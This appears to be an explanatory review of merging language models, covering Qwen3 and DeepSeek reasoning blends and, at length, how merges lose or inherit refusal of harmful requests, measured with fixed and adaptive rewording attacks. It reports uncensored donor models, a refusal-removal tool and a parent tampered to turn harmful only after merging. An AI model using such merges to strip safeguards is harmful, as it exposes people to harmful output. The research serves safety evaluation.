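Klagges and colleagues then merged two much larger models, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its direct-answer model V3-0324, which have 671 billion weights each. Every blend they tested worked. They released a variant that takes only some of R1's parts and uses about 40% fewer tokens than R1.

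### Why the Qwen3 models looked hard to merge

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, had reason to expect that blending Qwen3's Instruct and Thinking models would fail, because their weights were much farther apart than those of two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. They divided the length of the difference between the two weight vectors by the length of the Instruct model's vector, and got 7.9% for the 4-billion-weight models and 3.8% for the 30-billion-weight ones. The successfully merged pairs differed by only 0.55% and 0.64%. By the squared-distance rule from the previous section, and with equal curvature, merging the 4-billion-weight pair would do over 150 times as much damage as merging either of those pairs.

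The difference was also spread over a vast number of weights. Lan and colleagues tried to thin it out with DARE, but deleting only half of the changes almost completely destroyed the models' ability to produce language. Earlier fine-tuned models had still worked after 90% or more of their changes were deleted.

A short calculation suggests why. DARE gives the right change on average, but each single draw contains a random error. If DARE deletes a share p of the changes, the typical length of that error is

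√(p / (1 − p)) × length of the task vector

At p = 0.5, DARE adds a random error as long as the task vector, whereas plain interpolation adds none. For the smaller Qwen3 model, that error is 7.9% of the length of its weight vector. At p = 0.2 the error is half as long as the task vector, and DARE merges in the same study did work at that setting.

The distance seems less worrying when compared with other merges of reasoning models. OpenThinker had drifted 1.8% from its earlier version and merged well with it, while OpenThinker3 had drifted 20% and did not merge well. The Qwen3 pairs fall between these two. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) treats the similarity of the 4-billion-weight pair as reassuring, because the cosine of the angle between the models' weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer. But two vectors of equal length that differ by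 7.9% have a cosine of about 0.997, so the cosine is just another measure of the same gap. Neither figure is enough to tell whether there is a ridge of high loss between the models.

### What the blends could do

Lan and colleagues tested seven merging methods on both sizes of model: linear interpolation, SLERP, TIES, DARE, TWIN-Merging, EMR-Merging and LORE-Merging. TWIN-Merging separates what the parents share from what is particular to each. EMR-Merging rescales one combined set of changes for each parent. LORE-Merging estimates a common starting model and simple changes from it. The tests were three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a creative-writing benchmark.

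No linear or SLERP blend broke down. As λ rose from zero, answer length and mathematics accuracy changed slowly at first, then rose rapidly between about λ = 0.6 and 0.7. Some blends were more accurate than the Thinking model and used fewer tokens, such as the smaller model at λ = 0.8 and the larger one at λ = 0.7.

Most of the seven merging methods gave similar accuracy for a given answer length, though TIES did poorly with the smaller model. Even crude methods worked, such as copying weights from the Thinking model into the Instruct model only where the two differed most.

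*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures for the same Qwen3 models. The table shows its results for linear interpolation of the 4-billion-weight pair. The AIME score is the average over 64 attempts at each problem, and the last column is the share of AIME answers that contain the closing tag.

| λ | AIME 2025 | Tokens per AIME answer | GPQA | IFEval | Closing tag |
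|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 41.3% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 48.9% | 79.7% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 61.3% | 70.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 66.2% | 85.9% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 66.2% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4% | 22,813 | 65.8% | 86.6% | 99.9% |

At λ = 0.8 the blend scored within half a point of the Thinking model on all three tests and used 23% fewer tokens on AIME, so the saving in length is much clearer than any gain in accuracy. In *OckBench* (2025), which compares models by accuracy and token use together, a blend of the same two models was slightly less accurate than the Thinking model, scoring 20.0% compared with 22.0%. The Instruct model scored 13.5%.

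Wu and colleagues also concluded that plain interpolation beats task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Their comparison gave interpolation an advantage, because they tried several values of λ for it but only one setting of each other method for a given starting model. Lan and colleagues varied the strength of every method and found little difference between the methods. A poor setting can still produce very long answers. One task arithmetic merge averaged 22,042 tokens per answer on GPQA, more than twice as many as the Thinking model.

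The choice of direct-answer parent also affects the blend's score. Wu and colleagues replaced that parent with two other models and kept λ at 0.8. The AIME score was 81.9% with the original Qwen3-4B, which can answer either way, and 67.7% with the pretrained model. By the study's measure of weight difference, the two replacements were almost equally far from the Thinking model, and both were more than twice as far from it as the Instruct model was. Distance therefore can't explain the 14-point gap between them. The second parent's abilities evidently affect the score too, even when it contributes only a fifth of the blend.

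### Mixed formats and sudden changes

The table also shows a side effect of blending: IFEval scores fell from 83.5% to 68.8% at λ = 0.5, then recovered. Blends in the middle of the range often mixed the two parents' formats, which matters on a test of following instructions. In one example, the prompt asked the model to reply with only one of three phrases. At λ = 0.4, the blend reasoned for a long paragraph and then chose a phrase, but it separated the two with a marker meant for calling an outside tool instead of the tag that closes the reasoning. Software that removes everything before the closing tag would have left the whole paragraph in the answer.

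This example also shows that counting closing tags can underestimate how much a blend reasons. Lan and colleagues saw similar faults, including stray reasoning tags. Some blends scored lower on creative writing. Lan and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistent formatting, because human readers did not find the writing itself worse.

The switch to closing tags is sudden in several model families. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of AIME answers with a closing tag rose from 1.5% at λ = 0.55 to 48% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. Klagges and colleagues found an even sharper change in the DeepSeek blends, which usually wrote the tag when R1's share was at least 50.4% and generally did not when it was lower.

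The text can change suddenly even when the network changes gradually inside. Suppose that the logit of the closing tag, minus that of the most likely other token, rises linearly from −10 at λ = 0 to +10 at λ = 1. If all remaining tokens have negligible probability, the softmax gives the tag a probability of 0.2% at λ = 0.2, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Yang, Si and colleagues found gradual change inside the blends, where the main direction of variation in the hidden states followed λ closely, with a correlation of 0.974.

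### Are blends like unfinished training?

Lan and colleagues examined the jump in accuracy more closely, testing λ from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01 and repeating each experiment 20 times. For the larger model, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest test, scores only began to rise significantly at about 0.69. The gains came in a similar order for the smaller model.

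Skills can emerge in this order during training, with harder tasks improving later. Lan and colleagues therefore propose that a blend resembles a checkpoint saved partway through the training that turns the direct-answer model into the reasoning model. This would explain why the blends work at all. If the Thinking model's accuracy stopped rising before the end of training while its answers kept getting longer, it would also explain why some blends beat that model, because blending would undo the last and least useful part of training.

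The evidence for this idea is indirect. Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Alibaba did not train the models this way, and they say that their hypothesis lacks a rigorous mathematical basis. They also did not compare the blends with real intermediate checkpoints, which would be the obvious test.

Some results also fit the idea poorly. In Wu and colleagues' table, the blends with λ from 0.4 to 0.6 produce shorter AIME answers than either parent, whereas answers should get steadily longer as λ rises if training gradually lengthened the model's reasoning. The temporary fall in IFEval scores looks more like a conflict between two formats than a stage of learning, although real checkpoints can have such faults too.

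The order of the jumps also has a simpler explanation, which is that harder problems may take more steps. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and blending raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 98%, the chance of solving the problem rises from 12% to 67%. For a problem with 40 steps, the same improvement raises it from 1.5% to only 45%. Harder tests would then need a higher λ even if each step became more reliable smoothly. The checkpoint hypothesis may still be right, but the sequence of jumps is weak evidence for it.

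### Choosing the blend for each question

A fixed λ gives easy and hard questions the same treatment. Yang, Si and colleagues instead choose λ separately for each question, using a system called DAMI. One version needs no training. It asks both parents for an immediate answer and measures their confidence, C_I for the direct-answer model and C_T for the reasoning model. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position in the answer. Two quantities are then added:

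s = [1 − (C_I + C_T)/2] + |C_I − C_T|

The first part is large when both models are unsure, and the second when their confidence differs. A smooth curve converts the sum into a mixing weight:

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.3)/0.3))

If both models have a confidence of 0.9, s is 0.1 and λ is 0.34. If the direct-answer model has a confidence of 0.4 and the reasoning model 0.7, s is 0.75 and λ is 0.82. With these constants, λ stays between about 0.27 and 0.98, so even the easiest question is answered by a blend of the two models. At λ = 0.3, however, the Qwen3 blend never produced a closing tag, so an easy question still gets a direct answer.

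The other version trains a small model to score candidate values of λ for each question. The model learns from pairs of λ values, where the preferred value is the one that gives more accurate answers, or shorter answers if accuracy is about equal. With about a thousand training examples, its results were close to its best.

On five mathematics tests, the Qwen3-4B Thinking model averaged 88.2%. A fixed blend at λ = 0.7 reached 89.9% with 27% fewer tokens. The confidence method reached 90.7% with 40% fewer, and the trained method reached 91.6% with 29% fewer. Most of the trained method's gain over the fixed blend came from AIME 2025, where it scored 83.3% against 75.0%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain could easily be smaller on other questions.

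Choosing λ per question also has practical drawbacks. Building the merged weights takes about 5.3 seconds, or less than one second if both parents are already in the graphics processor's memory. With this time included, the two methods answered MATH-500 questions 1.46 and 1.86 times as fast as the Thinking model. But the system must store two models, and users whose questions need different values of λ cannot share one merged copy. This is a serious problem for a service that handles many requests at once.

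Other work varies the blend within the model. *GRIP* (2026) keeps both parent models frozen and learns a separate mixing weight for each module from a reward. *QA-Merging* (2026) adjusts the merge for each question by selecting layers. Interpolation can also add a skill to a reasoning model. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* fine-tunes a reasoning model on human solutions that contain no written reasoning, then merges the result with the original model, which restores the reasoning and keeps the new skill.

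### Merges that failed, and their ancestry

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, report much worse results when they tried to combine reasoning models with models for particular purposes, including safety. Their safety models were Instruct models with an adapter trained on examples of safe answers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, for merges of these safety models with five reasoning models. The last column shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which ranged from about 6 to 31 for the parent models.

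| Reasoning parent | Parent alone | Linear | TIES | DARE | Perplexity of DARE merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.2% | 50.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 505,970 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 86.4% | 50.6% | 79.8% | 64.9% | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.9% | 82.3% | 91.5% | 87.9% | 7.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.4% | 28.3% | 64.7% | 86.2% | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.1% | 75.3% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 10.6 |

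Performance collapsed in the first row. The safety parent scored 69.4% by itself, so even the linear merge did worse than both parents. The DARE merge wrote gibberish, so it fulfilled none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test.

The merge's choice of starting model explains much of the result in this row. The merge treats Qwen2.5-7B as the common starting model, but DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had produced by pretraining Qwen2.5-7B much further on mathematics. The task vector meant to capture reasoning therefore also contains all the changes from that pretraining. "Language Models are Super Mario", the paper that introduced DARE, had already shown that the method fails after long continued pretraining. In this merge, DARE deleted 90% of the changes, which made the random error three times as long as the task vector. After the merge scaled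 everything by 0.3, the error was still 90% as long as the original task vector.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the other DeepSeek models in the table directly from the starting model used in the merge. None of the merges at 14 and 32 billion weights had abnormal perplexity.

Yang, Si and colleagues blended the same R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its true starting model. GSM8K accuracy was 85.5% at λ = 0.3, 91.9% at 0.5 and 91.2% at 0.7, compared with 89.6% for the reasoning model alone. TIES reached 86.5% instead of collapsing. Even with the correct starting model, however, blending reduced accuracy on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the blend at λ = 0.5 scored 20%, while the reasoning model scored 43.3%.

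The Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models are even more closely related. By Wu and colleagues' measure, they differ from each other by 0.027, but from their pretrained model by 0.056 and 0.064 respectively. This suggests that they share much of their later training, and it helps explain why they blend so well.

Ancestry does not explain why the linear merges at 14 billion weights and with QwQ did poorly. The 14-billion-weight merge scored only 50.6% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but 80.8% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. A model that can solve most of the harder problems should get more than half of the easier ones right. The grading program may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format, a known risk with blends of this kind, but Yang, Qian and colleagues do not report checking for this.

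Some of their figures also need caution. Their linear, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges have the same GSM8K and MATH-500 scores to two decimal places whether the 7-billion-weight reasoning model is merged with the safety model or with a medical one, which is very unlikely for different models. The DARE score for Llama also repeats the 0.53% from the first row, although that merge had normal perplexity. Merges with a financial model do confirm the collapse at 7 billion weights for TIES (1.7%) and DARE (2.5%), but the linear merge scored 69.3%.

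### How ReasonAny combines the models

ReasonAny, the method that Yang, Qian and colleagues propose, adds only a small part of each parent's task vector. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the task vectors of the reasoning model and the specialist.
2. Run each parent on 100 examples of its own kind of task and calculate the gradient for every weight, which shows how strongly a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss.
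3. Select the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the specialist, and the 5% with the smallest gradients in the reasoning model.
4. Remove any weight that is on both lists.
5. Add the selected changes to the starting model at full strength, and leave all other weights as they were.

Unusually, the method takes the reasoning model's least sensitive weights. To justify this, Yang, Qian and colleagues added only part of the reasoning task vector to Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 83.2% on GSM8K when they added the 10% of changes at the weights with the smallest gradients, but it collapsed when they added the changes at the weights with the largest gradients.

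They conclude that reasoning ability lies mainly in low-gradient weights. But slightly changing a weight with a small gradient has, by definition, little effect on the loss, so selecting such weights may work partly because it leaves the starting model's own abilities intact. This matters most for the 7-billion-weight model, whose task vector includes changes from the extra mathematical pretraining.

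The full method avoided the collapse. When it was used to merge the reasoning model with the 7-billion-weight safety model, the merged model scored 86.3% on GSM8K, almost as high as the reasoning parent, and matched the safety parent's harmful-compliance rate of 8% on HarmBench. It kept much less of the reasoning parent's ability on harder problems. On MATH-500 it scored 69.4%, below both the reasoning parent's 86.2% and the safety parent's 74.0%. On AIME 2024 it scored 33.3%, well above the safety parent's 13.3% but far below the reasoning parent's 60.0%.

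## Refusal of harmful requests after a merge

A merged model can keep its parents' skills but lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually measure this loss with the harmful-compliance rate (often called the attack success rate), which is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. In a fixed-prompt test, they give the model a set list of requests and use classifier models to judge its answers.

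Many of the parent models available for merging have had their refusals deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 547 merges. Uploads rose from about 89 to about 338 a month after a tool that automates the removal came out in late 2025.

### The first measurements

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test how merging affects refusals. They merged each of two general instruction-tuned models with a specialist: Mistral 7B with the science model MAmmoTH, and Llama 3 8B with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM. Each merged model then answered 1,733 unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers. The table gives the share of answers labelled safe, so higher is better.

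| | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Specialist parent | 64.8% | 48.3% |
| SLERP, best of a grid of settings | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| TIES, best of a grid of settings | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| TIES, automatic search on subject questions | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| TIES, automatic search with safety data added | 78.1% | 96.0% |

The merges in the third and fourth rows beat both parents on questions in the specialist's subject, but their safety scores fell between those of the parents because they had acquired part of the specialist's willingness to answer unsafe prompts. "Best" in these rows means most accurate on the subject, regardless of safety. An automatic search that scored merges only on subject questions lowered safety further, and for the Mistral pair it produced a merge less safe than either parent.

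Hammoud and colleagues proposed treating safety as one more skill for the search to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the parents answer them, and Llama Guard picks out the refusals. The specialists write and answer a second set of questions on their own subject. An evolutionary search then tries many mixing weights and merge settings, and favours those with the highest score:

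score = −(loss on the refusals) − α × (loss on the subject answers)

With α = 0.3 and 1,000 examples in each set, the search took about 45 minutes on four A100 processors. The Llama merge gave safe answers 96.0% of the time, and its subject accuracy was only half a point below that of the best grid setting. Raising α to 1 lowered the rate of safe answers to 88.9% and did not improve accuracy.

Part of this improvement came from fixing a weak baseline. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the model-written subject questions with real exam questions, the score for the search without safety data rose from 79.8% to 89.7%. Adding real safety data raised it to 96.2%. The remedy also needs at least one parent that refuses reliably, because the search can only recombine what the parents already contain. The Mistral merge reached 78.1%, still far below its safer parent.

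The tests also covered a public seven-model merge that had been downloaded more than 3,000 times. It gave safe answers only 53.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% to 93.0% for its parents. All these models are now old, and the tests used only fixed prompts.

### The 120 merges of SkillSafe-Bench

A more systematic study, *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, August 2026), introduced SkillSafe-Bench, which varies one factor at a time. The researchers started with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and merged each separately with two donors, their term for the second parent. One donor was a copy of the starting model that they had fine-tuned on mathematics with an adapter. The other was a public "uncensored" copy whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse. They merged each pair with linear interpolation, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES,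 at five mixing weights from 0.2 to 1, for a total of 120 merges. In this section, λ is the donor's share unless stated otherwise.

Every merge answered the 400 requests in the HarmBench safety test. Two classifiers judged the answers, HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, and an answer counted as harmful only if both flagged it. To check this rule, the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand and agreed with it on 84. Since two judges can agree by luck, they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

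κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The joint rule scored 0.66, compared with 0.42 for Llama Guard alone and 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier alone. Requiring both judges was more cautious than using the HarmBench classifier alone, but it matched human judgement less well.

The table shows harmful-compliance rates, averaged over the four merging methods.

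| Starting model | Donor | Before | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| | Uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| | Uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| | Uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

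Qwen and Llama complied with steadily more harmful requests as the uncensored donor's share grew. The mathematics donor did not increase their compliance on this test. Mistral already fulfilled almost half of the requests before merging, and either donor increased that share by about the same amount.

Ma, Shi and colleagues found that most of the apparent safety gain from merging the mathematics donor into Qwen and Llama was a drop in false alarms from the two classifiers that judged the answers. Some HarmBench requests ask for the text of copyrighted works, and the classifiers flagged 21% of the answers to them. HarmBench's official check, which looks for verbatim copying, flagged none, either in the starting models or in the mathematics merges.

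The choice of merging method hardly mattered. For a given starting model, donor and λ, the four methods' rates were never more than 3.5 percentage points apart. The design leaves little room for a difference, however, because every merge adds a single donor to its own starting model S. For a donor B, linear interpolation and task arithmetic are then the same formula:

(1 − λ)S + λB = S + λ(B − S)

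TIES has no conflicts between donors to resolve here, so it only trims small changes. Linear interpolation and task arithmetic still differed by up to 2.6 points, which suggests that much of the 3.5-point spread was noise. The result shows that the method matters little when adding one skill to a model that already refuses harmful requests, but it is not evidence about merges of several specialists.

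The same formula helps to explain Mistral's results. At λ = 1, the merged model is the donor itself, so the last column shows that the mathematics fine-tune of Mistral fulfilled about 65% of harmful requests before any merging. The mathematics training had already made the model less safe, and the merges passed on that loss of safety in proportion to λ. Ma, Shi and colleagues instead conclude that any merge erodes the safety of a weakly aligned model.

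Tests with other donors for Qwen2.5-7B, all at λ = 0.6, fit this reading. A donor that fulfilled 63% of harmful requests on its own produced a merged model that fulfilled 47%, and a donor that fulfilled 68% produced one that fulfilled 62%. A donor's name does not reliably indicate its behaviour. Of six public copies of Qwen2.5-7B that their makers described as uncensored or similar, five fulfilled between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but one fulfilled 21%, almost the same as the original model.

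Merging in an adapter trained for a harmless purpose can also make a model less safe. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%. The same study proposes a repair that removes part of the donor's task vector. A later section covers this repair and other ways to restore safety.

### Tests that adapt to the model

In an adaptive test, the tester searches for wordings that get the particular model to comply. Ma, Shi and colleagues suspected that merged models could pass fixed-prompt tests but fail adaptive ones, because earlier work had found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A merged model might still begin with a refusal but lose whatever made it keep refusing when the request was reworded.

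The two main tests used a random sample of 50 HarmBench requests. The first is an automated search, run separately on each model. The second tries a fixed set of rewordings, so it adapts to the model only loosely. The tests also included three additional starting models, Qwen2.5-14B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate before and after merging in the mathematics donor at λ = 0.6. The fixed-prompt figures come from single merges, so they can differ slightly from the averages above.

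| Starting model | Fixed prompts | Search | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 64% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% → 14% | 20% → 10% | 54% → 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% → 14% | 28% → 32% | 16% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% → 8% | 22% → 12% | not reported → 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 10% | 48% → 28% | 76% → 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% → 65% | 50% → 54% | not reported |

The first five merges fulfil 2% to 14% of harmful requests on fixed prompts, but 14% to 70% when the requests are reworded. The Llama and Qwen2.5-7B merges are only two percentage points apart on fixed prompts, yet the Qwen merge fulfils about three times as many reworded requests. A low rate on fixed prompts is therefore a poor guide to how a merge will respond to someone who keeps trying.

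Most of this weakness existed before the merge. Gemma, the clearest case, was the safest of the six on fixed prompts, yet it fulfilled 64% of the reworded requests as Google released it and 60% after the merge. Qwen2.5-7B also had a high rate before merging, at 76%. The original suspicion was partly right, since fixed prompts did miss a serious weakness, but merging had not caused it in these models.

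Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception. Its rate on the reworded requests rose from 54% to 70%, but that is only eight more requests out of 50, which could be chance. Its rate on fixed prompts rose from 8% to 14% over 400 requests, which is less likely to be chance. A mathematics donor may therefore slightly weaken refusal even in a model that refuses well.

Merging in an uncensored donor can add a weakness that the starting model did not have. When Ma, Shi and colleagues merged one into Phi-4-mini, its rate on the reworded requests rose from 16% to 72%. The fixed prompts also detected the change, with the rate on them rising from 12% to 42%. Fixed prompts can therefore reveal a large change in one model, even though they are poor at ranking different models.

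The adaptive figures are rough because each comes from 50 requests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 48% under the search has a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 61%. Comparing answers to the same requests gives firmer evidence. For the Qwen2.5-7B merge in the table, eight requests that failed as fixed prompts succeeded under the search, and none changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split this uneven would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%.

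The two adaptive tests also rank the models' robustness differently. Gemma looks almost perfect under the search but very weak against the rewordings, while Phi-4-mini does better against the rewordings than under the search. Ma, Shi and colleagues rank the models by the rewording test because they think the search ran for too few steps to work equally well on every model. When they ran the search five times as long on the mathematics merges, Qwen2.5-7B reached 40% and Llama stayed at 12%. They did not report longer searches for Gemma or Phi-4-mini, so whether Phi-4-mini counts as robust depends on which test one trusts. All these rates are lower limits, since a more persistent tester could get higher ones.

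The researchers had planned to report a general gap between fixed and adaptive results only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged about 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 for Llama and 1 for Mistral, so they dropped that claim and reported the differences between models instead.

### Damage or inheritance?

These results could mean either that merging itself damages safety or that the merged model inherits its parents' safety behavior, good or bad. If the second is true, testing the parent models should roughly predict how the merged model behaves.

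Much of the evidence suggests that merged models inherit their parents' tendency to refuse or answer harmful requests. In SkillSafe-Bench, merges with the uncensored donor moved steadily from the starting model's rate to the donor's. Public models show a similar pattern. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 744 models on Hugging Face made by merging uncensored models with others. A random sample of 12 answered 65.8% of harmful prompts without refusing, and their parents answered 62.5%. One merge, Konstanta-7B, answered 58.2%, between its parents' 47.3% and 85.5%.

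Other merges also fulfilled more harmful requests than any of their parents, as the public merge of seven models did. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports examples on HarmBench. Two Mistral parents, a chat model and a mathematics model, fulfilled 54.8% and 46.0% of the requests. Their merges by task arithmetic, TIES and Breadcrumbs (another method that trims task vectors) fulfilled between 55.8% and 63.8%. A pair of 13-billion-weight models fulfilled 28.3% and 15.5%, while their merges by the same three methods fulfilled about 37%. Most Llama 3 merges had rates between those of their parents.

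One likely reason is that such merges have an extra parent. In SkillSafe-Bench, the starting model had already learned to refuse. Ma, Liu and colleagues started from the pretrained model and added the chat model as one of the task vectors. The task arithmetic formula for two parents can be rearranged to show what this does, with λ now scaling both task vectors:

S + λ[(A − S) + (B − S)] = (1 − 2λ)S + λA + λB

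At λ = 0.3, the pretrained model S makes up 40% of the merge. S has had no safety training, so the merge can easily be less safe than both A and B. In that case, the merge still inherits its behaviour from the models it combines, including S, which nobody tested.

Even a small share of a pretrained model can have a large effect. Gemma-3-12B's score on ToxiGen dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues blended in 10% of its pretrained version, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. ToxiGen measures toxic language, not refusal. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little. Hu and colleagues argue that such a blend is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their figures nearly support this, although some Qwen blends scored up to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. But the pretrained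 model is the wrong comparison for someone who expects the blend to behave like its instruction-tuned parent. The result also shows that a blend need not inherit its parents' behavior in proportion to λ.

The choice of merge settings can also make a model less safe. The automatic search by Hammoud and colleagues scored merges only on subject accuracy, and its results were even worse with three parents. The parents were safe 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of the time, but the TIES merge selected by the search was safe only 49.1% of the time. TIES with the best settings from a grid reached 76.5%. Both merges used the same parents and method, so the difference came from the criterion used in the search.

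The merging method matters more when only one of several parents supplies the refusals. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five experts from each of three small Qwen 3.5 models, one each on safety, mathematics, code, instructions and languages, and varied how long the experts trained. They then merged the five and measured how often the merged model refused HarmBench requests. The table shows each method's highest refusal rate at any training length.

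| Method | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 24.0% | 36.0% | 68.5% |
| DARE with TIES | 23.5% | 45.5% | 61.5% |

A plain average gives the safety expert only a fifth of the weight, which dilutes its changes. TIES drops small changes and averages only those that agree in direction, so a strong change from one expert can survive nearly intact. Kozodoi and colleagues also tried a greedy method that keeps an expert only if it raises accuracy on held-out questions. Its best result for the largest model was 23%, and they suggest that it may sometimes leave out the safety expert. Refusals can also displace another behaviour. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), refusals overwrote a model's ability to recognise harmful prompts.

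Inheritance therefore explains most of these results, if the starting model counts as a parent and each parent's share of the merge is considered. But testing the parents cannot replace testing the merged model, because the merge settings can change how much each parent influences the result. A malicious contributor could also tamper with a parent so that it behaves well alone and becomes harmful only after merging.

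## Why some behaviours survive a merge and others vanish

A merge with equal mixing weights can keep nearly all of one parent's behaviour and almost none of the other's. Much of this difference comes from the relative size of the task vectors, because a parent that changed a lot during fine-tuning can outweigh one that changed only a little. It also depends on whether the parents share the behaviour, since a merge tends to keep what both have and weaken what only one has.

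### How the larger task vector wins

The size of a task vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Suppose that parent A's task vector is four times as long as parent B's and that the two are at right angles, as real task vectors nearly are. Four weights are enough to follow both plain averaging and TIES:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
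| Parent A's change | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Parent B's change | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| **Plain average** | +0.325 | +0.35 | +0.225 | +0.20 |
| A after trimming | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Elected sign | + | + | none | + |
| **TIES result** | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.20 |

Plain averaging keeps exactly half of each task vector, but half of A's vector is still twice as long as the whole of B's. Whatever remains of B's behaviour has to work in a network whose weights have moved much further in an unrelated direction.

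Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, express the imbalance as an angle. If δ is the smaller vector's length divided by the larger one's, and the two are at right angles, then

cosine with the larger vector = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cosine with the smaller vector = δ/√(1 + δ²)

With δ = 0.25, the merged change has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with A's change and 0.24 with B's, so it points almost the same way as A's. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the merge loses B's skill. The formula alone doesn't prove that, because half of B's change is still present and the outcome also depends on how badly A's changes disturb B's skill.

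TIES is worse for B. It trims each vector separately, keeping the two largest of its four changes, so this step favours neither parent. But when the parents' changes to a weight have opposite signs, the sign election keeps only the larger one. At weight 1, A's change is +0.80 and B's is −0.15, so TIES discards B's change and applies A's at full strength.

One can calculate how much of B's task vector ends up in the merged model M, where S is the starting model:

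share of B kept = (M − S)·(B − S) / |B − S|²

Plain averaging keeps 50% of each vector. TIES keeps 87% of A's vector and −27% of B's, so it moves the model slightly away from what B learned. If B's changes were four times as large, making the two vectors equal in length, TIES would keep 33% of B's.

### A harm grader merged with a refuser

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, from July 2026, describes a real merge with an imbalance of about this size. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to label each prompt with one of four harm levels. They fine-tuned another copy on WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests written to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

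| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
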